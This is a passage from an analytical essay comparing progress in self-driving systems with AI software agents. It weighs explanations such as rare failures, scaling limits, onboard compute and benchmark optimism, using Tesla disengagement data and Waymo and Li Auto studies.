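The number of failures available to Tesla therefore grew about 15-fold during years of slow progress. The counts are crude, because many owners had older software and the tracker's volunteers aren't typical drivers. But a general shortage of failures can't explain the plateau between early 2023 and late 2025, though a shortage of each particular kind could. Over the same three years, mileage rose 53-fold while the distance per critical disengagement rose only 3.5-fold. If mileage is a fair proxy for training data, more data brought sharply diminishing returns.

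The general shortage of critical disengagements may only be starting. In early 2026, Tesla was on course for about 10 billion miles that year. At v14.3's rate, those miles would produce 5.7 million critical disengagements, which would be the first fall in the series.

Tesla could test the rarity explanation by sorting its takeovers by cause. If rarity is the obstacle, takeovers should now have more causes than in 2022, and each cause should be rarer. If a few common causes still account for most takeovers, the obstacle is something else.

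### Scaling studies of driving models

Scaling studies measure how a model's errors fall as it gets more data, parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) or training computation. The largest one for driving is Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. The data covered 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. Each model took five seconds of traffic as input and predicted how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds.

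Prediction errors fell smoothly as training computation rose. The researchers then put the models in control of a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time. They counted a failure if the car caused a collision, or if it got much further or much less far than the human driver had. Failures fell too, along a curve of this form:

failures = a × C^(−b) + K

C is the training computation, a and b set the height and steepness of the curve, and K is a floor that more computation can't lower. Halving the part above the floor takes 2^(1/b) times as much computation. If b were 0.2, each halving would take 32 times as much. A domain with a small b would therefore improve slowly even if its training computation grew as fast as in other domains.

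A real floor on the failure rate would eventually stop the driving horizon from growing. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that the floor they found comes mainly from limited data, overlapping training examples and the simplified scene descriptions given to the models. They also warn that their compute budgets span too narrow a range, little more than a hundredfold, to establish a law for driving failures.

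Their most relevant result for the rarity explanation is that, for a given amount of training computation, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed much more data. One reason they suggest is that most driving is routine, such as going straight, so it takes a lot of driving data to include anything unusual. At the average human rate in Waymo's cities, 5.6 million miles would include only about 21 injury crashes. But they also suggest a reason unrelated to rarity, which is that driving requires less stored knowledge than language.

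Smaller studies reached a plateau sooner. In *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025), which used a public Waymo dataset, doubling the parameters beyond a certain size improved training accuracy by only 2%, and the model began to memorise its data. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that a model trained to imitate human drivers improved in simulation up to about 20,000 scenes and then levelled off. A lack of data explains the first plateau, but the second is harder to explain that way because adding scenes had stopped helping.

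Driving may be improving more slowly partly because models learn little from each mile. The steering and braking recorded in a driving log give a large network little information to learn from. Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *DriveVLA-W0*, call this a "supervision deficit" and also train the model to predict future camera images, so that it can learn much more from every frame.

None of these studies measured miles between interventions on real roads, but the carmaker Li Auto has published figures that come closer. According to 42HOW's *LI Auto i8 Launches*, its cars went about 10 kilometres between interventions when engineers wrote the driving rules by hand. Lang Xianpeng, who runs the company's autonomous driving research, said in July 2025 that about a year of training a single network on human driving had raised this to 100 kilometres. The article elsewhere gives about 200. Either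 figure implies a doubling every three or four months, as fast as the recent growth in time horizons on software tasks. However, Li Auto changed its whole design at the same time, so the gain can't be credited to data alone. The distance also started very low, and even 200 kilometres is only 124 miles. But Li Auto's count includes takeovers for discomfort, and Tesla's v13.2 averaged only about 82 miles per disengagement of any kind.

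### The limits of the car's computer

A car must decide in a fraction of a second using its onboard computer, while a software agent can work on a problem for minutes before it acts. Patel suggested to Karpathy that this keeps driving models small, perhaps tens of millions of parameters, and that most office work has no such limit. Karpathy roughly agreed. Grid Robotics's *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) uses the term "capped scaling" for the general problem that a robot has to become more capable within a fixed deadline, whereas language models have improved partly by taking longer to answer.

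The deadline matters for safety. In a simulated city that kept moving while the AI deliberated, GPT-6 Astra took 7.7 seconds per decision on the hardest routes, long enough for a car at 30 miles an hour to travel more than 100 metres. Slower models collided more often. Li Auto's driving model makes about ten decisions a second, or one every 1.3 metres at the same speed. METR, by contrast, gave its software agents enough computation that more would not have improved their scores.

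It's less clear that the deadline slows growth. If the best driving models are 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computation, the car's computer isn't yet the main constraint. Baniodeh and colleagues also found that a small model could rival a larger one by generating more possible paths, up to a point after which the larger model used computation more efficiently.

The limited computing power in cars could become a constraint later. In Waymo's study, the best model size grew as training computation to the power 0.63, so with 1,000 times more computation, the best model would be 78 times larger. A model with 100 million parameters would grow to about 8 billion. In 2025, the largest model in Li Auto's cars had 4 billion parameters, and the company had compressed the model's calculations to fit the chip.

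One weak piece of evidence comes from Tesla. AutoTechInsight's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite* reports that v14.3 came with a rewritten compiler, the software that translates a network into instructions for the chip. A better compiler can free up computing time, but the distance per critical disengagement hardly changed from v14.2.

A direct test would run recordings of takeovers through a much larger version of the same network, with no time limit. If the larger network avoided most of the mistakes, the car's computer would be the bottleneck. If it repeated them, better training would matter more than a better chip.

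### The lack of a cheap score

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* attributes the rapid progress of coding agents to four conditions: tests run in seconds and either pass or fail, agents read and write text directly, decades of public code exist to learn from, and practice environments are easy to copy and reset. All four are weaker in the physical world. A car may have to drive 1,750 miles to produce one critical takeover, and nobody can then rerun that moment on the road with different software.

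Simulation supplies part of what is missing. Li Auto tested its software over 40 million kilometres in the first half of 2025, all but 20,000 of them in simulation. The average cost was half a yuan per kilometre, compared with 18 yuan for road tests in 2023. OpenDriveLab's *World Engine* reports that further training cut a Huawei driving system's collision rate by up to 45.5% across more than 10,000 simulated scenarios. The system had already learned from more than 80,000 hours of real driving. If collisions on the road fell by 45.5%, one round of training would lengthen the distance between them 1.8-fold, which is about a year and a half of progress at METR's rate for Tesla.

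It is hard to tell whether this happens on the road. OpenDriveLab also reports a drive of about 200 kilometres in Shanghai with no disengagements, but a drive of that length rules out only disengagement rates above one per 67 kilometres. A simulated score can also reward the wrong behaviour. Waymo's test counted a car as failing if it made much less progress than the human driver, even though hanging back is sometimes the better choice.

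Computer use provides a partial comparison, because agents there work from a screen instead of text. Their time horizons are much shorter than in software but have grown at similar rates, so working without text seems to have lowered the horizon without slowing its growth. Computer-use benchmarks still check results automatically, so they don't show what happens when tasks lack both text and automatic checking.

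Companies could test this explanation with data they already have by comparing each software version's score in simulation with its takeover rate on the road. If the score doesn't predict which versions need fewer takeovers, developers can't yet use simulation to check driving software the way they use unit tests to check other code.

### Whether benchmarks flatter the other domains

The time horizon for driving may be growing at the ordinary pace for real-world work, while benchmarks overstate growth in other domains. METR expects benchmark tasks to be easier than real ones. It also says researchers may build benchmarks where they expect progress soon, which would bias the growth rates as well as the horizons.

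A gap between benchmarks and real work can explain slower growth only if it widens, because a constant gap lowers every horizon by the same factor. To turn 2.8 doublings a year on benchmarks into 0.6 in practice, the gap would have to grow about 4.5-fold every year. At that pace, it would reach the 33- to 41-fold size that Ramez Naam calculated in under two and a half years. Naam also found that the gap was widening, so this explanation could in principle account for the whole difference.

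A robotics benchmark can greatly overstate a model's ability. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that models that succeeded on more than 90% of tasks in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, dropped to around 50% when researchers varied the scenes and instructions. But harder tests don't necessarily mean slower growth. A system built on GPT-6 Astra reached 94% on the varied tasks within weeks of that model's release.

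Software lacks an equivalent of the disengagement log, a record of how long agents work on real projects before a person has to correct them, with one definition kept for several years. Researchers could also measure the same driving systems in simulation and on the road. If horizons doubled every few months in simulation but every 20 months on the road, the gap between software and driving would come from the use of benchmarks rather than from driving itself.

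### Whether long horizons grow more slowly

Another reader of Kwa's preliminary chart noticed that horizons had grown fastest in domains where they were short and slowest in domains where they were long. Driving fits this pattern, since by METR's conversion Tesla's v10.12.2 had a driving horizon of about 2.2 hours in 2022, longer than the 110-minute software horizon of o3 three years later. A field that has already made its easy gains might well improve more slowly, and self-driving is an old field. Karpathy mentions a Carnegie Mellon University truck that drove itself on roads in 1986.

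Some of the pattern could be an artefact of measurement error, because a domain whose first measurement is too high will appear to have a long horizon at the start and slow growth afterwards. But to account for the whole difference between 0.6 and 2.8 doublings a year over three years, Tesla's starting figure would have to be more than 90 times too high. Neither sampling error nor the assumed speeds could introduce an error nearly that large.

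The pattern is weaker in METR's fuller comparison. Computer use began with much shorter horizons than software, so under that pattern it should have been catching up, but it grew at about the same rate. METR cautions that it had very few domains with short horizons. Software is stronger evidence against the idea, because the longest horizon there has now reached about a working week and is still doubling every few months.

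Differences in effort are harder to dismiss as an explanation. Spending on language models has risen enormously, and that young field may have received more new money and computation each year than driving has. Plotting each domain's doublings against training computation or spending instead of time would test this. Driving might then look no slower than software, but the test would require Tesla and Waymo to disclose what they spent on each version of their systems.

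### What v14 and v15 add

Tesla's distance per critical disengagement rose fourfold in the 16 months from v13.2 to v14.3, a doubling every eight months. Both versions ran on the same HW4 computer, so the hardware can't have been the main limit on v13. The driving horizon was also already at its longest when this gain came, which is the opposite of what we would expect if long horizons grow slowly.

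Tesla's jump is harder to reconcile with the rarity explanation if each doubling is supposed to take more work than the last. It fits Karpathy's version, in which each additional nine of reliability takes equal work, and it fits a change of method that let Tesla learn more from the failures it already had. It also fits Tesla catching up with a leader, but so would almost any improvement by a company that is behind. As for the benchmark explanation, a doubling every eight months is still only about half as fast as the rate for software, and one jump can't establish the normal pace of real-world work.

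Version 15 could be more informative. Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in critical interventions and attributes it to a new vision encoder, the part of the network that interprets camera images. Faisal reports that the encoder learned from millions of internet videos. At METR's rate for self-driving, a 25-fold gain would take almost eight years. Patel had suggested to Karpathy that self-driving took so long largely because its engineers had to solve basic perception and common sense, which newer models get from general training. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of this newer models really get that way.

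The claim still lacks a baseline. But if owners' logs confirm even a sixfold gain on the same hardware, training on non-driving video will have produced a larger gain than the 53-fold rise in yearly mileage did between 2022 and 2025. The slow growth up to v13 would then look much more like a result of how Tesla trained its models than a permanent feature of driving.
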